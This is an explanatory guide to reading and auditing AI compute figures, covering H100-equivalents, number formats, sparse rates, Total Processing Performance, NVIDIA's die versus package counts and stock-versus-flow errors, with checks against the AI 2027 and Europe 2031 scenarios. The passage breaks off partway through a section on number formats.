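# H100-equivalents, FLOP and chip counts: how to read and audit the compute stock in an AI scenario

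## Compute stocks, number formats and the parts of an AI chip

Compute, short for computing power, is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and AI forecasts usually estimate how much of it the world will have. Data centres run chips of different ages from different designers. To add them up, forecasters convert each one into a common unit, most often the NVIDIA H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The size of a compute stock in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of H100s that would have the same total peak computing rate. A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses for each number, so a figure in H100e is incomplete without the number format used in the comparison.

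*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. The number of factories needed for that growth depends on which chips supply it. The extra 90 million H100e could be 90 million H100s, or 15 million of NVIDIA's later Rubin chips if each has six times the H100's 16-bit rate, as Dean projected. Dean also expected a Rubin to contain about 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100, so 15 million Rubins would use as much silicon as 36 million H100s, or 40% of the silicon in 90 million H100s. Part of the rise could also come without any added production, if a forecaster counted the new chips in a number format with fewer bits than the one used for the old chips.

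### Operations, rates and number formats

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate of such operations, and the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. A training run has a size in FLOP. A chip has a speed in FLOP/s. Time connects them:

FLOP performed = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

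Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At the 40% utilisation that Dean assumes, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

Writers often drop the "per second" from compute rates. Dean, for example, gives the H100 "1e15 FP16 FLOP in raw performance", which is a rate. The abbreviation FLOPS is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the plural of FLOP or FLOP per second. You can usually tell a rate from a total by its magnitude. About 10^15 for one chip, or 10^23 for a world with 100 million H100e, has to be operations per second, while 10^26 for a training run has to be a total.

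The number format sets how many bits store each number and how those bits are divided between its sign, scale and digits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. One of the two FP8 types that NVIDIA (2022) introduced with the H100 has one bit for the sign, four for the scale and three for the digits. Three bits allow only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2, spaced an eighth apart, so the chip stores 1.3 as 1.25. FP16 has ten bits for the digits and stores 1.3 as about 1.2998.

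Shorter number formats are less accurate, but the chip runs faster with them. The wiring to its arithmetic units carries a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so it delivers twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, and designers build the multipliers to process them at that rate. NVIDIA says FP8 doubles the throughput of 16-bit arithmetic and halves the storage. The H100's rated speeds match that doubling, at about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit.

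This pattern in chip design has exceptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes peak rates as "usually" inversely proportional to bit width. The H100 breaks the pattern at 32 bits, where its general-purpose units perform 67 trillion operations per second, about a fifteenth of the 16-bit rate. The faster rates come from NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices that do most of a neural network's computation.

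A comparison of two chips can also mix number formats. NVIDIA announced the H100 as having roughly six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100. That figure is correct, but it compares the H100's 8-bit rate with the A100's 16-bit rate, since the A100 had no FP8. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain was 3.2-fold, and the change of format accounts for the remaining factor of two.

### Sparse rates and Total Processing Performance

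Chip makers also publish rates that include work the chip skips. Developers can set many of a trained network's parameters to zero without much harm, and if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the H100 can skip the multiplications by zero. Its dense rate counts only the operations it carries out, while its sparse rate also counts the skipped ones and is exactly twice as high. A network gets no benefit unless its developers have pruned it to that pattern. Qualcomm (2025), which also makes AI processors, describes the dense figure as the "true hardware performance". It also separates sparsity from quantisation, which keeps every parameter but stores each in fewer bits. The two gains are independent, so they multiply.

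NVIDIA's H100 web page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both sparse rates. The dense rate at 8 bits is also 1,979 trillion, so a reader who sees that number without a label can't tell whether it is the sparse 16-bit rate or the dense 8-bit rate.

| H100 (SXM version) | Dense rate, trillion operations/s | Sparse rate, trillion operations/s | Dense rate × bits |
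|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16, BF16) | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1,979 | 3,958 | 15,832 |

In its H100 whitepaper, NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at over 32 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second), counting sparse 8-bit operations. The dense 16-bit figure for the same server is just under 8 petaFLOPS. Dividing the first figure by the dense 16-bit rate of one H100 would wrongly give about 32 chips instead of eight.

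The last column of the table is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that comes from US export controls on chips. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 in the formula reflects the datasheet convention of counting this as two operations, so where a supplier quotes multiply-accumulates directly, the auditor has to double them. The Bureau counts only dense rates, adds up the rates of all the processing units on the chip, and uses the highest result across number formats. Its main threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100 scores about 15,800, more than three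 times the threshold.

TPP is useful because multiplying by bit length cancels the speed-up from shorter numbers, so the H100 scores the same in either format. It is not a speed, so 15,800 TPP does not mean 15,800 trillion operations per second. If an H100 comes out near 31,700 TPP, someone has multiplied the sparse rate by the bit length instead of the dense rate. Forecasters differ on whether to base H100e on TPP, as Dean does, or on dense 8-bit rates, as Epoch AI does.

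### Wafers, memory and packaging

Making an AI chip requires three main inputs.

The computing part of an AI chip starts as a logic wafer, a silicon disc on which the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC prints many copies of the same circuit. The wafer is then cut into individual dies. The H100's die measures 814 mm² and has 80 billion transistors. Performance density, the usual measure of how much computing a chip gets from its silicon, is TPP divided by die area. For the H100, it is about 19.4.

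A die of that size is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers who want much more silicon per chip have to join several dies in one package, the finished unit that also contains the memory. "Chip" usually means the package, so a chip count can stay flat while the number of dies doubles. Copies of the same die can also differ in speed. NVIDIA's design has 144 processor blocks, but the SXM version of the H100 uses 132 and the PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, uses only 114. Leaving some blocks idle lets NVIDIA sell dies with a few defects. The "H100" in H100e is the SXM version.

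High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the computing die. It is ordinary working memory built as a stack of dies, with connections running up through the stack. The H100 has five stacks, which together hold 80 GB and can pass up to 3.35 terabytes per second to the computing die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to move from the HBM3E generation to HBM4 in the second half of 2026.

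H100e does not measure memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has 141 GB of memory, 76% more than the H100. Two stocks of equal size in H100e can therefore differ by that much in the amount of memory needed to build them.

TSMC joins the parts by a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, while many interposers are still part of a single wafer. Then it cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a substrate, the base that connects the package to the rest of the server. The interposer has to be larger than the combined area of the dies and stacks on it. According to TSMC's *CoWoS*, the standard silicon version reaches about 2,700 mm², and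 two other variants cover larger sizes. A wafer yields fewer packages when they are larger, so the number of chips a given CoWoS capacity can produce depends on package size.

Because the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, an auditor will find two kinds of wafer in the same documents: logic wafers, which hold computing dies, and CoWoS wafers, which hold interposers. They come off different production lines, and adding them gives a meaningless total.

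AI chips have used very different shares of the world's logic, packaging and memory supply in recent years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each went to the four leading US designers, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. In 2024 and 2025 they used only about 11% of leading-edge logic capacity, because phones, PCs and networking chips compete for the same wafers. They used nearly all CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and still roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded it. In the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the HBM. AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for logic wafers, whereas more HBM or CoWoS required new capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and logic supply to tighten as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

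### Stock, flow and the sources of growth

The compute stock is all the computing power accumulated by a date. The production flow is what factories make in one period. They obey a simple identity:

stock at year end = stock at the start + production in the year − retirements

Dean's forecast has a world stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 60 million more made during 2027, which gives 100 million at the end of 2027. Someone who mistook the 100 million for 2027 output would overstate Dean's production forecast by two thirds. If a stock grows by a factor g in a year and no chips are retired, a share 1 − 1/g of the year-end stock must be new, which gives a quick check on such numbers. For 2027, g is 2.5, so 60% of the year-end stock must be new, which matches the 60 million made that year.

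The compute stock can grow tenfold without a tenfold rise in annual production, because each year's output adds to the existing stock. If the world held 10 million H100e and kept making 10 million a year, it would reach 100 million after nine years without new production lines. Dean's path reaches 100 million much sooner, so annual production has to rise about five and a half times, from 11 million H100e in 2025 to 60 million in 2027.

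Published figures include both stocks and flows, often from the same source. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a stock. Epoch AI's statement that new global capacity is doubling every nine months describes a flow, with quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its stock, arguing that this matters little because the market is growing so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the total.

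A compute stock measured in H100e can grow in four ways. Factories can make more chips. Designers can make each chip faster in the same number format, by putting more silicon into the package or getting more operations out of each square millimetre. Developers can switch to arithmetic with fewer bits, which raises the count if a forecaster rates new chips at the lower precision and the H100 at the higher one. Companies such as Google and Amazon can also install more custom accelerators, which are AI chips designed for their own data centres. These chips have different wafer, packaging and memory needs from NVIDIA's.

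The number of chips shipped and the average power of each chip can rise at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU accelerators, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power of those shipments doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100e, so the average TPU shipped was about 21% more powerful (2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21). An auditor who assumed that the number of packages had also doubled would have overestimated that quarter's shipments by the same 21%.

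## Finding out what a scenario's number counts

An auditor asks seven questions about any compute figure. Three are about the unit, namely which reference chip and number format the figure uses and whether it counts packages, dies or silicon area. The other four are about which chips the figure covers. The table answers all seven for the forecast behind AI 2027 and for the database that most directly tests that forecast.

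| Question | Dean, for AI 2027 | Epoch AI, chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Which reference chip? | H100 | H100 |
| Which number format? | TPP for H100e; 16-bit for totals in FLOP | Dense 8-bit rate |
| Packages, dies or area? | Silicon area in "H100-sized" units | Packages |
| Stock or output? | Both, in separate rows | Both, as quarterly sales and a running total |
| Sold or installed? | A year's output joins the stock that year | Delivered, though perhaps not yet running |
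| Retirements? | Chips last about four years | None subtracted |
| Which makers? | Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4 | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei, Cambricon |

The two sources give similar figures. Dean projected that factories would make 11 million H100e in 2025 and that the stock would reach 18 million by the end of that year. In its methodology documentation, Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025 and about 20 million in total. Since the definitions differ in most rows of the table, some of this agreement is coincidence. The estimates are also rough, with most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extending about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure.

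### The reference chip and the number format

A unit named after the H100 need not measure computing rate. Dean changes units partway through the forecast, in order to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, usually limits how fast a model produces text, so that part of the forecast uses "H100-bandwidth-equivalents" of 3.6 terabytes per second each. (This is the midpoint between two versions of the H100.)

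For late 2027, Dean assumes 10,000 purpose-built chips, each with the computing rate of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. This hardware equals 1 million H100e or 2 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents. Someone who copied the 2 million into a table of H100e would overstate the company's research effort by a factor of two. Comparing it with the company's total would reveal the error, because Dean allocates 6% of the company's 15 million H100e to this work, or about 0.9 million.

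Using TPP or dense 8-bit rates gives the same result for chips that double their speed when the bits halve, but the choice matters when a chip departs from that pattern or its published specifications disagree. For example, Epoch AI collected three published figures for Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese accelerator: 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 345 trillion at 16 bits, and a TPP of 4,493. Dividing each by the H100's figure gives 0.26, 0.35 and 0.28 H100e, so the highest result exceeds the lowest by about a third. Epoch AI uses 0.26 and treats it as uncertain. When an H100e figure has no stated format, readers can't tell which of these choices was made, and the problem is worst when the format changes between two rows of one table.

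### Silicon area in AI 2027

Dean's production table gives 25 million for 2027 in a row measured in H100-sized chips. It is easy to take that for the number of chips that factories make, but the row measures silicon. One unit is the area of one H100 die, however many packages that silicon ends up in. Dean then multiplies the area by the average performance density of the year's chips relative to the H100:

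25 million H100-sized areas × 2.4 = 60 million H100e

To get packages, an auditor needs the silicon in each one. If every chip made in 2027 were a Rubin with 2.4 times the H100's silicon, 25 million units of area would yield about 10.4 million packages. The other route gives nearly the same result, since 60 million H100e at 6 H100e per Rubin is 10 million packages. (The two factors of 2.4 are different quantities that happen to coincide. One is performance per square millimetre and the other is square millimetres per package.)

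The 2027 column gives four possible answers to "how many chips?": about 10 million packages, 25 million H100-sized areas, 60 million H100e made that year, and 100 million H100e in the stock. Dividing the stock by the number of H100-sized areas gives four H100e per area, but the forecast's figure is 2.4.

The forecast itself contains a small mismatch of this sort. To show that AI chips used little of TSMC's capacity in 2023, Dean assumes 2 million H100-sized chips out of a possible 70 million, or 3%. The production table lists 3 million H100-sized areas for that year, or 4.3%. The 2 million matches the table's figure for H100e. The difference doesn't affect the argument about wafers, because either share is tiny, but the same substitution in 2027 would replace 25 million H100-sized areas with 60 million H100e.

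### Dies and packages in NVIDIA's own counts

Headlines about AI hardware usually give a number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip the H100 is). For NVIDIA's recent chips, that number has sometimes meant packages and sometimes computing dies. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has one die per package, so the two counts are equal. Blackwell, the next generation, and Rubin after it have two dies per package.

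NVIDIA at first counted a Blackwell package as one GPU. Its Blackwell rack is called the NVL72 because NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip connection, joins 72 packages in it. At NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said that calling the Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong" and that from then on each die would count as a GPU (transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). The change was not meant to apply to Blackwell, but it did apply to Rubin. Huang presented the Rubin rack as NVLink 144, though Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on NVIDIA hardware, points out that it would still hold 72 packages, the same as the Blackwell rack.

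Seven months later, in Washington, Huang applied the new rule to Blackwell after all. In the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang reports 6 million Blackwells shipped, and 20 million GPUs for Blackwell and early Rubin together through 2026, compared with 4 million for Hopper over its whole life. Huang did say that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package". Epoch AI found the same explanation in small print on the slide and reads the 6 million as 3 million packages. Its own model, which divides NVIDIA's revenue by estimated prices, gives 2.54 million packages by that date. Epoch AI leaves the 15% gap between this estimate and 3 million partly unexplained, but the estimate rules out 6 million packages.

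Some coverage left out the qualification. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped and 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, and it described the NVL144 as a rack of 144 Rubin GPUs. These figures are correct under the die rule, but a reader who knows that a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s will apply that ratio to a count of dies, when it applies to a whole package.

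NVIDIA then went back to counting packages. In a January 2026 press release, NVIDIA (2026) called the Rubin rack the Vera Rubin NVL72 and said it combined 72 Rubin GPUs. The rack itself is the same, and NVIDIA gave a total of 3.6 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic under both names. Lockwood noted after the reversal that the proper name had become unclear. In the published transcript of its March keynote, NVIDIA (2026) still counts packages, but it reuses the old names for larger machines.

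The Decoder reports that these machines use Rubin Ultra, a later chip with four computing dies per package. The 2025 plan put 144 packages in one rack called NVL576, a name that heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) traces to 144 packages times four dies. That rack, Kyber, is now called NVL144. Tom's Hardware (2026) confirms that it holds 144 packages and reports that it has slipped to 2028. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip research firm, lists the Rubin Ultra NVL576 as a system of several racks. Huang said in March that optical links join racks of 72 to reach 576.

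| Name | Announced | Packages | Computing dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, one rack | March 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, one rack | March 2026 | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, several racks | March 2026 | 576 | 2,304 |

"NVL144" without a date can mean 72 packages or 144, and "NVL576" can mean 144 or 576. An auditor who finds either name in a scenario should look for the chip's name and the year before multiplying anything.

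### How far the headline moves

Suppose an auditor wants to test AI 2027 against NVIDIA's figure of 20 million. That figure is in dies, so it equals 10 million packages. At Dean's rate of 2.5 H100e per Blackwell package, that is at least 25 million H100e, and somewhat more because the faster Rubins are included. Mistaking the dies for packages would double the result to at least 50 million.

Dean projected that all makers together would produce 36 million H100e in 2025 and 2026. NVIDIA's figure excludes China, Hopper chips and other makers' products. A figure of 25 million or a little more therefore fits within the forecast, while 50 million would exceed it by 39% before adding any other maker. An auditor who arrived at 50 million by misreading a footnote about dies would wrongly conclude that AI 2027 had badly underestimated production.

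The comparison with Hopper moves too. Twenty million is five times 4 million, but in packages the ratio is 2.5.

A price check exposes the problem without any knowledge of chip design. Huang valued the 20 million GPUs at $500 billion, or $25,000 each. That is too low for a Blackwell package sold in a rack system, which Epoch AI prices at $33,000 to $42,000 for the first version and more for its successor. Halving the count to 10 million packages gives $50,000 each, which is too high. But the $500 billion also includes networking equipment, according to an NVIDIA clarification reported by Wccftech, and that would explain the excess. There is no similarly good explanation for the $25,000 figure.

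If the 6 million already shipped were packages, they would amount to 15 million H100e, about the size of the entire world stock in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The die count is still the better number for some purposes, such as comparing amounts of silicon. Dean takes a Blackwell package to have twice an H100's silicon, so 6 million Blackwell dies are about 6 million H100-sized areas. An auditor can compare that directly with the 9 million that Dean projected for all makers in 2025. Neither figure should be compared with one in H100e, because both measure silicon area.

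### A stock against a year's output

The usual mistake is to compare an accumulated stock with a year's production. Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100e makes the world look 80% ahead of Dean's forecast if it is compared with the 11 million he forecast for production in 2025. Dean projected a stock of 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's total is 11% above that, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

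NVIDIA itself has mixed up a cumulative total and a future flow. In October 2025 Huang said that $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin business would come in the next five quarters. Wccftech reported NVIDIA's correction that the sum was cumulative for 2025 and 2026, and that 30% of it had already shipped. That left $350 billion for the five quarters, so Huang had overstated the coming flow by 43%. The chip counts on the slide are consistent with this, since 6 million of the 20 million dies is also 30%, which leaves 14 million dies, or 7 million packages.

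Some tables list a figure for new chips beside a figure for the whole stock. For 2027, Dean lists a data centre power requirement of 550 watts per H100e and a total requirement of 62 gigawatts. Multiplying 550 watts by the stock of 100 million H100e gives only 55 gigawatts. The 550 watts evidently applies to chips made in 2027, because adding up each year's output from 2024 onward at that year's own wattage gives about 64 gigawatts, close to the listed total. Using 550 watts for the whole stock would understate the power demand of the older chips.

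An output figure also has to be matched to the right calendar year. NVIDIA's financial year ends in January, so its fiscal 2025 was mostly calendar 2024. Epoch AI records NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing as $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so a figure assigned to the wrong year can be off by a factor of 2.6. Epoch AI spreads NVIDIA's fiscal quarters over calendar quarters to avoid this error.

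### Sold, installed and retired

A chip count may cover chips that have been packaged at TSMC, sold, delivered, installed or put to use. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but its evidence doesn't always allow that. For Google's TPUs, its documented method counts the chips Broadcom manufactures, which may include some that Google has not yet put to use.

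The best evidence for Amazon's Trainium2 count is the company's statement in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million chips, which could mean that they were delivered or that they were running. Epoch AI leans towards running, because Amazon also said customers had taken all the capacity. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million from satellite images and other evidence about Amazon's data centres. Using Amazon's figure instead lowers the count by 1.1 million chips, or roughly 0.7 million H100e.

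How long a chip takes to become useful is harder to pin down. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) follows one chip generation at Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. Microsoft had its first Blackwell NVL72 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released its first model trained partly on such racks in December 2025, and the first trained entirely on them in February 2026. These gaps of 14 and 16 months overstate the delay in installing a chip, because they include the time to build large clusters and to train and test the models. But they show that a chip sold in one year may contribute nothing to a finished model until the next.

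When a stock grows as fast as AI 2027's, even a short delay before chips start work greatly reduces the computing power available. Dean's table treats each year's output as available by the end of that year. If chips instead took six months to start work, the stock running at the end of 2027 would be the stock made by the middle of the year. That would be about 63 million H100e instead of 100 million, assuming the stock grew at a constant percentage rate from 40 million at the start of the year. Six months is only an illustration, but a scenario that uses the compute available for training to date an AI system should include some delay, and an auditor should ask how long it is.

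Retirements matter much less for the present stock. Dean assumes that chips remain usable for about four years, and the table is roughly consistent with this. Output from 2023 to 2027 sums to 103 million H100e, and another 2 million existed before then, for a total of 105 million. The stock at the end of 2027 is 100 million. Retiring the chips made before 2024 accounts for 4 million of the difference, and rounding can explain the rest.

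Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years and subtracts nothing. A simple formula shows when that is safe. If output grows by a factor g every year and chips last L years, then the share of all chips ever made that has retired is

retired share = 1 / g^L

With output growing 2.5-fold a year, the share of cumulative sales already retired is 6% if chips last three years and 0.4% if they last six. Epoch AI is therefore right that leaving out retirements has little effect today. If growth slowed to 1.25-fold and stayed there, the shares would rise to 51% and 26%. A running total of sales would then be a poor measure of the stock, so the method that works for 2025 would fail for a scenario set in the 2030s.

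People disagree about whether owners will keep old chips running. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's work falls by 70–80% in two years. Huang said in his March 2026 keynote, according to NVIDIA's transcript, that cloud prices for the company's six-year-old Ampere chips were rising. Huang has an interest in long-lived GPUs, but both claims can be true at different times, since a shortage makes old chips worth running. Neither claim changes a count in H100e, because an ageing chip keeps the same weight until its owner switches it off.

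### Which chips and makers

Dean's floors are just below the specifications of the A100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2021. The TPP floor of 4,000 is about a quarter of the H100's TPP, and the density floor of 4 is about a fifth of its density. The H20, which NVIDIA designed to comply with US export controls and sold in China, falls below the TPP floor at 2,368, but Epoch AI counts it. Analysts cited in Epoch AI's documentation think NVIDIA shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips amount to only about 150,000 H100e, or 3% of the 5 million Dean gives for that year's world output. Counted as chips, they are a quarter as many as all the Hoppers that Huang reported, a total that excluded China.

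Amazon's older accelerators probably fall below the floor as well. Epoch AI rates Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100, and earlier chips at about 30% of a Trainium2. That makes the earlier chips about a fifth of an H100 each, or a TPP of around 3,100. Because weak chips add little compute, floors like these barely affect a total in H100e, but they can greatly change a chip count.

Chipmakers left out of a count need more care. Epoch AI does not track the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's Gaudi, or chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It estimates that together these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which could still be about 2 million H100e in a stock of 20 million. Dean's estimate for 2024 includes chips from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and AMD but does not mention Huawei. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000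 in 2025.

Comparing NVIDIA alone with a world total is the mistake with the largest effect. Dean estimates that NVIDIA made about 60% of the world's AI compute in 2023 and 2024. At that share, its shipments would fall about 40% short of the forecast even if world production matched it exactly.

A figure for one company may count the chips it owns or the chips it uses, and the owner and user of a chip are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates ownership from use, as does Dean, who projects that in late 2027 Microsoft will own 18% of the world's compute and OpenAI will use 20%. Much of this is the same hardware, which OpenAI rents from Microsoft, so adding the two shares would count many chips twice.

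### What Europe 2031 inherits

*Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI, bases its compute forecast largely on the one for AI 2027. It measures the world's AI compute in gigawatts of data centre power rather than H100e, and forecasts a rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. The team started from a projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and lowered it because they expect shortages of lithography machines to slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold.

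A gigawatt is defined without a reference chip or number format, but converting between gigawatts and computing power requires an assumption about how many watts each H100e needs. Dean uses one to get gigawatts from H100e, and a reader needs one to turn the scenario's gigawatts back into computing power. Dean has 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half of Europe 2031's figure for practically the same moment, although Dean's stock of 18 million H100e is close to Epoch AI's 20 million. Most of the gap must come from watts per H100e, which are about 830 in Dean's forecast and 1,500 if 30 gigawatts runs 20 million H100e.

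Epoch AI's figures support the higher number. Its 15 million H100e would draw over 10 gigawatts at the chips' rated power, and Epoch AI says servers, networks and buildings roughly double the draw, which gives at least 1,300 watts per H100e. At that rate, 370 gigawatts would run about 280 million H100e. At the 550 watts that Dean assumes for chips made in 2027, it would run about 670 million. Both totals are compatible with the scenario's headline, but neither is a forecast, because chips in 2031 should need less power per H100e than either rate.

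The choice of unit also changes each country's share. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5% of current AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Those two shares imply that China's hardware draws about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. Europe 2031 discloses this and defends using gigawatts on the grounds that power-grid planners need them, and that the comparison between the US and Europe is unaffected because both buy the same hardware.

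AI 2027 gives China a steady 12% or so of the world's compute in H100e. The comparable figure in the other scenario is 5%, not the 11.5% that seems to match. Part of the gap between 12% and 5% is a difference in scope, since Dean's 12% covers the compute that China uses, including smuggled chips and some in Malaysia and Singapore.

The last difficulty is that chips retire. Europe 2031 checks that its forecast of 373 gigawatts is feasible by estimating how many AI chips the world's lithography machines could make. With half of their capacity, they could make 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031. This compares six years of output with the stock running at the end of 2031, which is fair only if few of those chips retire before then. With Dean's four-year chip life, chips made in 2026 and 2027 would be gone by the end of 2031, and factories would have had to make them in addition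 to the 373 gigawatts still running.

If the stock grew 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.5-fold in 2027, those early chips would come to about 70 gigawatts and raise the requirement to roughly 440 gigawatts. That is above the range the team called conservative, but far below the 780 to 870 gigawatts the machines could produce if they made only AI chips. The forecast would still be physically possible, but AI would need more than half of the world's most advanced lithography capacity.

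## Choosing the number format for the conversion

Once an auditor knows which chips a figure covers, converting them takes one division:

H100e per chip = the chip's peak rate ÷ the H100's peak rate

For most chips, the result is nearly the same in any number format. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100e at 16 bits, at 8 bits and by TPP. Rubin is an exception, worth anywhere from 4 to 25 H100e depending on the format.

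### Rubin in every format

NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 in 8-bit. In NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, it lists 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference (running a finished model). Footnotes label the 50 as a sparse rate and the other three as dense. The table divides each rate by the H100's dense rates, and Rubin's TPP by the H100's.

| Rubin's rate | PetaFLOP/s | Over the H100's 16-bit rate (0.989) | Over the H100's 8-bit rate (1.979) | TPP over the H100's TPP |
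|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit, dense | 17.5 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 | 35.4 | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 | 50.6 | 25.3 | excluded |

The ratios 4.0 and 8.8 compare the two chips in the same format. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so its fastest format is 8-bit, and 17.7 is the ratio when each chip runs in its fastest dense format. The 25 is harder to defend because it compares Rubin's sparse rate with the H100's dense rate. With the H100's sparse 8-bit rate, the ratio falls to 12.6. The large ratios in the 16-bit column put the H100 at a disadvantage because they compare its 16-bit rate with Rubin's 8-bit or 4-bit rate. One of them is also 17.7, so an unlabeled 17.7 could come from either comparison.

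For Rubin, the TPP calculation gives 64,000 with 16-bit arithmetic (4,000 trillion × 16) and 140,000 with either 8-bit (17,500 × 8) or 4-bit (35,000 × 4). The export rules use the highest result, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000, or 8.8 H100e. Using only the 16-bit rate gives 4.0 H100e, which understates the chip's TPP by more than half.

Methods that work for the H100 can cause errors when converting Rubin. The H100's sparse rate is exactly double its dense rate, but Rubin's is only 1.43 times as high, because the gain comes from what NVIDIA calls "adaptive compression". Halving Rubin's sparse rate of 50 petaFLOP/s therefore gives 25, when the dense rate is 35. Rubin's 8-bit rate also depends heavily on the format. Epoch AI accepts either FP8 or INT8, a whole-number format, as a chip's 8-bit rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's INT8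 rate at only 250 trillion operations per second, a seventieth of its FP8 rate. An auditor who used that INT8 figure would rate Rubin at 0.13 H100e.

The spread is just as wide for a whole data centre. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubins, which is about 160,000 H100e at 16 bits, 350,000 at 8 bits, 710,000 in dense 4-bit and a million in sparse 4-bit. Power per H100e falls from about 620 watts at 16 bits to 280 at 8 bits, and Dean's 550 watts for chips made in 2027 lies between them. A scenario that converts gigawatts into H100e therefore needs to state its number format, just as one that starts from chips does.

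### Which units show a gain from lower precision

A unit based on one number format misses speed gains in the others. If a scenario measures chips by their 16-bit speed, a new chip that doubles only its 8-bit speed counts for no more than its predecessor. Measuring by 8-bit speed includes that gain but misses improvements made only to 4-bit speed.

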